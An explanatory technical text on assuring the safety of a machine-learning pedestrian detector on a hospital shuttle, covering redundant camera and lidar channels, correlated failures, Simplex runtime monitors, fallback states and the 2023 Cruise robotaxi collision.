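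Some people will appear less than 15 metres ahead, perhaps from behind a parked ambulance. For pedestrians hidden from view, the European Commission requires a vehicle to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h must stop completely. No detector can ensure this if someone steps out a metre ahead, so the shuttle must also be required to slow down beside parked vehicles.

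### The York lane-centring study

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to trace each requirement on a network back to a hazard. Their example is a car that stays in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second, using a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The requirements become more specific in three stages:

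1. The probability that the car leaves the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
3. The network must have an accuracy of at least 0.889. It must find more than 91 per cent of real markings, and more than 99.5 per cent of the markings it reports must be real.

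The link between the position limit and the network's accuracy is weak. The York team modelled errors as building up from frame to frame and calculated that the network needed an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then chose 0.889, which allows four times as many errors, arguing that other parts of the system offer protection and that offline validation supported the lower figure. That may be reasonable, but they left the full derivations to a later paper, so an assessor could not check how much each protection contributes.

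The position requirement has a different problem. The York team reused 0.66 as a limit on the network's mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the 0.66-metre limit it is meant to enforce. Because the mean squared error is an average, the requirement also permits long runs of large errors if the network does well the rest of the time.

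Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that a probability does not protect against a failure that recurs whenever a particular input does. Developers have to remove such failures, and if validation reveals one, they must repeat the safety process. The York team also propose dividing the ODD into parts, such as sunny and rainy conditions, and setting requirements for each. For the shuttle, this would prevent good results in sunshine from hiding poor ones in rain. Engineers would record the conditions they judged irrelevant so that a reviewer could challenge the choice.

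### Whether the detector should carry a safety function

The team could avoid these difficulties by being as cautious as a rail supplier and giving the learned detector no safety function. The detector would help the shuttle drive smoothly around people, but only the lidar function would be relied on to stop it, so retraining the detector would require much less new evidence.

The lidar function misses 1 person in 2,000, which is 1,000 times the permitted rate. To meet the target without the detector, the team would have to make the lidar function 1,000 times more reliable or fence the route so well that someone was in the path only once every 500 hours. Fencing might work in a warehouse, but hospital staff and patients have to cross the roads. Driving at walking pace would make collisions less severe and leave more time to stop, but it would give staff no advantage over walking. The operator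 therefore gives the detector part of the safety function, and has to produce evidence that it misses no more than 1 person in 1,000.

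## Designing redundant channels

A channel is a chain of parts, from sensor to command, that can carry out a safety function by itself. The shuttle has two channels for stopping when someone is in its path, the camera detector and the lidar function, and each has to detect the people the other misses. How well this works depends mainly on how often both miss the same person, but also on how the designers combine the channels.

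### Ways to combine channels

The simplest arrangement is duplication with comparison, in which two channels do the same job and the system reacts if their results differ. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives two examples from the 1980s. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. In a railway system around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Comparison detects a fault but doesn't identify the faulty channel, so it suits systems that can respond safely to any disagreement. The A310 could land without the automatic control, and a train can wait at a red signal.

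A system with three channels and a two-out-of-three vote can keep working when one channel fails. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. A single sensor therefore cannot prevent braking by missing a pedestrian or cause it by reporting one who isn't there.

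In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. Zero misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove a miss rate of zero, so Werling and colleagues estimate the rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. To get the same estimate by testing only the finished car, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many. This reduction in testing depends entirely on independence, which they assume only for a first analysis. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* likewise requires an analysis of independence before a developer uses redundancy to justify less testing.

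The shuttle stops if either channel detects a person, rather than comparing the channels or taking a majority vote. It therefore misses someone only when both channels do, but it also stops for false alarms from either one. If the designers required both channels to agree before braking, to avoid false alarms, the shuttle would miss about 1 person in 667, which is more than either channel would miss alone.

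Identical channels share every design mistake, so designers make the channels different. In the robot described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), each sensor has its own channel and feeds several algorithms. One lidar algorithm detects high-visibility vests, and another detects any object in a given volume of space. Both are simple enough to run on a microcontroller, while the camera algorithms run on a larger computer. The design leaves out a lidar network for recognising pedestrians because that network works too much like the one on the stereo camera.

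ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a requirement between independent channels, which it calls ASIL decomposition. For example, two channels that each meet ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement, which makes each cheaper to develop. Each channel must still meet the original safety requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues conclude that perception channels cannot do this, because each will miss some objects even when it works as built, so they develop every channel to the full level. By that reasoning, the shuttle's team could not relax the development of either detection channel just because there are two.

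### The chance that both channels miss

The chance that both channels fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails given that the first has failed. For the shuttle:

P(both miss) = P(lidar misses) × P(camera misses, given that the lidar has missed)

If the channels are independent, the camera still misses 1 in 1,000 of the people the lidar misses. Multiplying 1/2,000 by 1/1,000 and by two demands an hour gives one collision per million hours, exactly the target. The calculation assumes that every double miss causes a collision, and the result leaves no margin for other causes, such as brake failure.

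If the camera misses 5 per cent of the people whom the lidar misses, the shuttle hits someone every 20,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows, even though the camera's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000.

| Case | People in the path | Camera misses, among people the lidar misses | Collisions per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 2 per hour | 0.1% | 1 |
| Some overlap | 2 per hour | 5% | 50 |
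| Some overlap, with a fence | 1 per 50 hours | 5% | 0.5 |
| Complete overlap | 2 per hour | 100% | 1,000 |

Testing the two channels separately does not show how often both miss the same person. Suppose the camera misses 1,000 people in a million and the lidar misses 500. The expected number missed by both is 0.5 if the channels fail independently, and 25 if the camera also misses 5 per cent of the people the lidar misses. The team therefore has to run both channels on the same people and record which ones each misses.

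A fence that cuts demands from two an hour to one every 50 hours brings the rate down to half the target, even with the overlap. The lidar on its own would need a fence ten times as effective. The hospital would still have to direct staff and patients to a few gated crossings where the shuttle always stops. The calculation also assumes that the remaining demands are no harder than before, but people who get past a fence may be children who have crawled under it or confused patients out at night. If the camera missed 10 per cent of the people in this group whom the lidar missed, the rate would rise to the target.

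### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs determines the output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted program.

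Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures too. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

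Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the teams. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

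P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average failure probability. The variance in failure probability across inputs adds to this, so programs fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

The same reasoning can explain the shuttle's 5 per cent. Suppose all the misses fall on 2 per cent of people, such as those half hidden by parked vehicles. A camera that misses 1 in 1,000 people overall must then miss 1 in 20 of this group, and a lidar that misses 1 in 2,000 overall must miss 1 in 40. Even if the two channels fail independently within the group, the camera misses 5 per cent of the people whom the lidar misses.

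However, different inputs can be hard for different channels. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later refinement of the theory that allows for this when programs are developed by different methods. Two such programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop gives an example from an experiment with reactor protection software, where one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong at the same time. This is the theoretical argument for using different kinds of sensor, since darkness makes people hard to detect with a camera but not with a lidar.

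Critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment objected that students are not professional developers. Bishop also points out that the interceptor problem contains many "or" conditions, which hide errors on most inputs and reveal several programs' errors together on the rest. The problem may therefore be close to a worst case. Results from other experiments vary. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, an average voting group of three failed only 4 times less often than a single program, compared with about 13 times less often in a later flight-control experiment.

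Ambiguous and incomplete specifications were a major source of shared faults in these experiments. In an experiment on reactor shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those caused by the specification. For the shuttle, if the requirement for both channels omits patients lying on the road, two excellent teams may both build channels that miss them.

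In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Agents from several companies wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the language did little to help. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

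Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of that 387, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. When two of the three programs make the same mistake, the group outputs the wrong answer, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

None of this quantifies how dependent a new system's channels will be. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A team that multiplies the failure probabilities of two channels is therefore relying on an assumption it cannot fully test.

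### How far networks and sensors err together

Much of the recent evidence on neural networks concerns language models, because researchers can easily put the same questions to many of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote was still wrong on some of these because models that were wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

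*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the correlation between different models' errors in estimating quantities. The correlation was 0.591, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical apart from size. At that level, averaging 30 answers from different models reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.65 independent answers (30/(1 + 29 × 0.591)).

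Choosing models from different suppliers seems to help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or basic design, or are similar in size. But in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families changed the rate of shared error by less than one percentage point, and the estimation study found no clear difference between families. The 2025 paper also finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory because a good model's remaining errors tend to be on the hard cases. These figures do not transfer to camera images, but they are a reason not to assume that a second camera network from another company fails independently of the first.

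There is more direct evidence for sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same driving scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The table gives the miss rates calculated from their counts. It also gives the product of the two networks' miss rates, which is how often both would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

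| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| At 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

Within 10 metres, the networks missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The miss rates are high partly because they cover every object in single frames, whereas the shuttle has about ten frames to find a person.

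This data is not evidence that the shuttle's factor of 50 is too pessimistic. The camera network misses 18.7 per cent of all objects and can miss at most 100 per cent of those the lidar misses, so the ratio here could never exceed 5.3. For a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, the ratio could be as high as 1,000.

Werling and colleagues say that using sensors that work on different principles reduces the influence of shared factors but often cannot eliminate it. Radar and lidar, for instance, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Werling and colleagues therefore estimate each channel's performance separately for each scenario, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane, and then combine the results according to how common each scenario is. In the shuttle example, measuring both channels on the half-hidden 2 per cent would reveal the true collision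 rate. This method works only for scenarios that a team has thought of and can find enough examples of.

### Cameras alone or several sensor types

Car makers disagree about whether a driverless vehicle needs more than cameras. Tesla is the best-known advocate of cameras alone, while Waymo and BMW combine them with lidar and radar.

The argument for using only cameras is that a vehicle needs them anyway, to read signs and traffic lights, and that people drive mainly by sight. Each additional type of sensor also adds cost, wiring, calibration and software that can fail. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes the use of several sensors as a major source of complexity, and recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

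Sensors can also disagree, and the software must then determine how much to rely on each. Many designs use learned weights for this, and Cao and colleagues point out that engineers cannot inspect them before deployment. If the weights favour the lidar in the wrong place, the vehicle may not respond to a person whom the camera detected. Cameras are also better than lidar at detecting some small objects, and camera networks are improving. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the proportion of pedestrians that only the camera detected rose from 6.4 per cent with the weakest camera network to 13.7 per cent with the strongest.

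Using several types of sensor helps because some failures come from the image itself. The National Academies committee notes that distant objects, low light, rain, fog, snow and smoke can make an image ambiguous. Better training cannot recover information that the image does not contain, and a second camera has the same problem. A lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. In the data from Cao and colleagues, the lidar found 72 per cent of the nearby objects that the camera missed, so it was valuable even though its failures were not independent of the camera's.

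A camera-only shuttle would need a detector that misses no more than 1 person in 2 million, which is 2,000 times better than its current one. Such a detector is possible in principle, but its maker would have to demonstrate that miss rate for a single channel, which would take a very large number of tests. Disagreement between channels is also a less serious problem for the shuttle than for a car that blends its sensors, because either channel can stop the shuttle. This causes some unnecessary stops, which are tolerable at 20 km/h if the braking is gentle but could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. The hospital operator therefore has good reason to keep both types of sensor.

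### Finding common causes

A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For hardware, engineers often estimate a beta factor, the proportion of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. IEC 61508 provides a method for scoring it, based on factors such as how well the channels are separated. Beta factors are typically between 1 and 10 per cent, but they cover only equipment failures, so they don't account for cases where two working sensors both miss a person.

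A shared power supply is the easiest common cause of failure to find, because the team can trace it on a wiring diagram. If one voltage converter supplies both the camera and the lidar, its failure disables both. Separate supplies reduce this risk, and brakes that engage when power fails address the remaining risk.

Calibration is harder to check. To combine the sensors' measurements, the software needs the exact direction in which each sensor points. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration faults can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. If a knock bent the bracket that holds both of the shuttle's sensors, each channel could place a person beside the path instead of in it. Separate mounts would help, as would regular checks against a signpost at a known position.

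An error in a shared map can make both channels fail if each uses the map to ignore objects outside the road. If the hospital moves a crossing and nobody updates the map, the camera and the lidar may both detect a person there and discard the detection. At least one channel should use the shuttle's steering angle and speed, without the map, to determine what is in its path.

Training data is a shared cause whenever both channels contain learned components. Werling and colleagues train their camera, lidar and radar networks on separate data sets and check the training tools for errors. But separate data sets can still have the same gap. If both come from sites with few wheelchair users, both networks may miss people in wheelchairs. The shuttle's lidar function can avoid this problem by stopping for any solid object in the path without trying to recognise it. It needs no training data and can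 override the learned detector.

A software update can introduce the same fault into both channels at once. The operator can update one channel and run it for a while before updating the other, but must first test that the old and new versions work together. Code that both channels share, such as the program that timestamps their measurements, needs extra care because staggering the updates does not protect against a fault in it.

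Both channels also depend on the same brakes and road surface. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance a vehicle needs to stop. A team that treats the two effects as independent will underestimate the risk, because they tend to occur together. The shuttle's stopping distance of 9.3 metres assumes that the tyres can deliver the planned braking, so the team should check that figure on wet roads and set a lower speed limit for rain if it does not hold.

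## Runtime monitors, fallback and safe states

Even with two detection channels, the shuttle needs a rule for what to do when one fails, or when the camera network reports a clear road and the lidar does not. Designers handle these cases with a runtime monitor, which checks a learned component during operation and can overrule it or hand control to a simpler one. The shuttle's lidar function is such a monitor because it can stop the vehicle whatever the camera network reports.

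### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal operation. A second controller, simple enough for engineers to prove correct, is designed only to keep the system safe. A switching rule gives control to the simple controller when the system gets close to a dangerous state. In the shuttle, the capable controller is the camera network and the driving software, and the simple one just applies the brakes.

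The rule has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe, so engineers work backwards from what that controller can do. Suppose the monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to react and the shuttle then brakes at 3 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it needs this much road to stop:

distance = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 3)

At 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), the shuttle travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and 5.1 metres while braking, about 7.9 metres in all. The rule is therefore to brake if anything solid is in the path within 7.9 metres. At 10 km/h, the distance falls to 2.7 metres. Because this is an emergency, the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², which exceeds the usual limit for standing passengers.

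The monitor should not interfere with a normal stop, which starts 9.3 metres from the person and uses gentler braking. The shuttle stays at full speed until it is 8.4 metres away, while its brakes respond, and then slows fast enough to stay outside the trigger distance. If the network misses the person, the shuttle travels 1.4 metres past the normal braking point, which takes a quarter of a second, before the monitor brakes.

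However, the 7.9 metres include no clearance, so the bumper would stop where the person is standing. The team can add about half a metre before the monitor starts to interrupt normal stops. For more clearance than that, normal braking would have to begin earlier too. The calculation also assumes the person stands still. Someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.4 m/s would cover 3.3 metres in the 2.35 seconds it takes to stop, which raises the trigger distance to 11.2 metres.

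Simplex is attractive because its safety case rests on the simple controller and the switching rule, so retraining the camera network doesn't invalidate it. But the rule is only as reliable as the information it uses. Sha designed Simplex for control systems, where the monitor can often measure what it needs, such as an aircraft's speed and angle, whereas the shuttle's monitor first has to detect the person.

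### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the design to finding obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that its monitor uses a conventional lidar algorithm, which groups laser returns by their geometry and involves no learning. Within stated limits, the algorithm is certain to find any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

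y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be. This gives a maximum speed at which the vehicle is sure to stop in time.

For the shuttle, suppose k is 0.03 and b is 0.1 metres. At 7.9 metres, the monitor is guaranteed to detect only obstacles at least 0.34 metres tall. That includes a standing adult, but detection of a patient lying on the road, perhaps 0.25 metres high, is not guaranteed until the shuttle is 5 metres away. To stop within 5 metres, the shuttle could drive no faster than 15 km/h. The team could accept that speed, or keep 20 km/h and admit that the proof does not cover people on the ground.

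Perception Simplex treats every obstacle in the monitor's field of view as if it were in the vehicle's path, and its only response is a full stop. A car using it may therefore brake for a van parked in the next lane. The monitor could avoid such stops by using the learned component's estimate of where the lanes are, but safety standards generally do not allow a safety function to use unverified information.

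Synergistic Simplex relaxes this separation in both directions. When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the constraint that the action broke, such as the position of an obstacle, instead of overriding the planner at once. The planner then proposes another action. If this one passes the monitor's check, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the monitor brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the vehicle always stays safe if the check never passes an unsafe action, the vehicle starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.

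The monitor may use a learned output only if that output is independent of the function being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. For example, a monitor that guards against missed obstacles may use lane detection, but not an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that step could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

Bansal and colleagues tested the second link in a driving simulator, running each design ten times per experiment. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed in every run without a monitor, while neither monitored design crashed. With the obstacle in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only 1 of 10 runs, while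 the version that used lane information finished in 7. They tested the first link in a different simulator, where the car replanned in time to finish 29 of 39 runs.

The tests covered only stationary obstacles, with perfectly working sensors, correct lane estimates and clear weather. The proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary, although it still holds if they are moving away. Bansal and colleagues describe people and vehicles crossing the path as an open problem, and these crossings are the main problem on a hospital site.

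The independence condition also leaves a gap, because it requires that neither function feed the other but allows both to depend on a third. In the experiment, lane estimates and obstacle detections came from one network using the same camera and lidar data, so bad data could corrupt both. The proof does not cover that case. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk there as marginal, but by their own formula it can be large. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a failure by itself, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault also misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the chance of failure is f₁ under Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under Synergistic Simplex. With values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, those chances are 10 per cent and about 51 per cent.

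The shuttle could get most of the benefit without relying on the learned camera network. If a monitor already calculates the shuttle's path from its steering angle and speed to guard against map errors, it can also use that path to ignore people on the pavement.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A lidar monitor checks only whether there is an obstacle in the path. Other monitors check for signs that the learned component is currently unreliable. The safety argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory provide for guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the shuttle, these guards could check the visibility, whether the camera is still sending new images, and whether the vehicle is braking for what its sensors detect.

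Checking the environment is hard because the conditions a system is meant for, its operational design domain (ODD), are not the same as the conditions its network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have had too few training examples for the network to learn it. Even with enough examples, the network can fail on a sign because of how the developers trained it.

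An input is out-of-distribution if it differs substantially from the training data. In a covariate shift, the probability of an input, p(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. This can happen when developers train a network on daytime images and then use it at night, or when a worn camera mount vibrates or fog is heavier than expected. In a semantic shift, the content is new, like the motorised stretcher on the hospital site.

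Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much runtime monitors help when a network has to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that matched the runway too loosely. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

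They then added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal landing approach.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected images with extreme values.
- The model monitor recorded the range of values inside the network when it was right on training images, and rejected new images that produced values outside that range.

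The table gives their results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among images the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
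| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 41 per cent of all images to do so. They catch errors on 9.7 per cent of images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2 per cent. The images that pass are hardly more reliable than before. Only the model monitor clearly beats chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are not yet available enough of the time for safety-critical use.

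The out-of-distribution monitor did better on deliberately damaged images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images and the monitor rejected every image, which is the right response to a broken camera. In the thickest fog, it missed errors on only 1.2 per cent of images, but it also rejected 66.6 per cent that the network had handled correctly. It mostly failed to detect a medium level of blur like frosted glass, leaving undetected errors on 32.7 per cent of images. The monitor was simple by design and a better one may improve on all these numbers, but the results suggest that such monitors are more useful for detecting gross changes than for predicting individual mistakes.

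Any threshold trades missed errors against false alarms, and even a low false-alarm rate can stop a vehicle often. The shuttle's camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1 frame in 1,000 and the shuttle stopped each time, it would stop 36 times an hour. Requiring ten rejected frames in a row would remove most of these stops, but it takes a second, in which the shuttle travels 5.6 metres. A milder response would make false alarms less disruptive. The shuttle could slow to 10 km/h after a few doubtful frames, since it then needs only 2.7 metres to stop, and speed up again when the images return to normal.

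### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

When a monitor takes control, the right action depends on whether the machine has a state in which it can do no harm. A fail-safe system goes to such a state when something breaks. A road vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, typically because other channels take over. Some robots fall over when they lose power, so cutting the power is not always safe even for machines on the ground.

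In degraded operation, a system continues with less speed, range or function instead of stopping, usually for a limited time. For example, a driverless car needs enough steering, braking and sensing to reach the hard shoulder if its main computer fails in the middle lane of a motorway. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of driving functions.

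The time limit matters as much as the reduced speed. Suppose the shuttle's lidar breaks down once in 10,000 hours and leaves only the camera detector, which misses 1 person in 1,000. If the shuttle takes two minutes to reach a stopping place, it meets 0.067 people on average, so the chance of missing one is about 1 in 15,000. Given how often the lidar breaks down, that is 0.007 collisions per million hours, well within the target of one. If the operator let the shuttle finish an eight-hour shift on the camera alone, the figure would be 1.6, and this fault alone would exceed the target.

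### The minimal risk condition

In road vehicles, the fallback is meant to reach a minimal risk condition. CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), part of a European glossary of automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot continue its trip. The reason might be a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated driving system, or departure from its ODD. Recent UN drafts call the same idea a "mitigated risk condition", which may be a better name because stopping rarely removes all the risk.

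Under proposed UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, in the nearest parking space or after leaving the highway. The guidance does not prescribe how the vehicle reaches this state, because that depends on the situation and what the vehicle can still do.

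This flexibility lets designers meet a lower standard by building a less capable system. If the shuttle's designers never gave it the ability to pull over, the best condition it can attain may be a stop across the ambulance entrance. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school centre that studies technology, distinguishes between the condition a system can attain and the condition people should expect of it. The expected condition takes account of the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle, but makes no allowance for the limits of the driving system, so a less capable system has to meet the same standard.

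SAE, the engineering society, raised related points about the UN drafts in April 2026. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a vehicle leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way, whether or not a person is available to take over. In another submission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its risk condition in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts with others on the way. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station might therefore never be reported as a failure.

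For the shuttle, the team could mark stopping places on the map and match the response to the fault. The shuttle would have to stop immediately, wherever it is, for a brake fault, but could drive slowly to the next lay-by if a camera were dirty. Either manoeuvre has its own hazards, which the team has to analyse as carefully as those of normal driving.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her at roughly 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

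Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to the reports Cruise published in January 2024, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, it was programmed to clear the lane and reach a minimal risk condition at the roadside. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

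Pulling over is a reasonable response to many faults, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a danger to others. Here the software pulled the car over based on the same perception that had just failed. In terms of the Simplex architecture, staying still was the vehicle's only safe action, and the fallback did not check for this. A safer rule would be to stay put after any contact with a person or an unidentified object until someone has looked. This will sometimes leave a car blocking the road, so the rule needs a quick way to get someone to look.

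Cruise's conduct afterwards did it more damage than the crash. Its staff showed journalists a video that ended before the car moved off again. The next day, they met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), NHTSA and other agencies. Staff intended to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

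The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Within a month, Cruise halted its service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and lost its chief executive. California's utilities commission later fined it $112,500. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, mattered less to General Motors than the loss of the permits and public trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

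### Handing control to a human

A vehicle with a driver's seat can also fall back by asking the person in that seat to take over. On SAE's driving automation scale, a Level 3 system drives by itself but relies on a person who is ready to respond, while a Level 4 system handles its own fallback. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* notes that some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition automatically in certain places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so everywhere in their ODD.

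The weakness is that a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the road again. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver ten seconds to take over before the car starts its own manoeuvre. At 31 m/s, the highway speed in the York lane-centring study, a car travels 310 metres in that time. The system therefore has to detect the problem early and keep driving safely during that time, which it may be unable to do if its own failure caused the takeover request.

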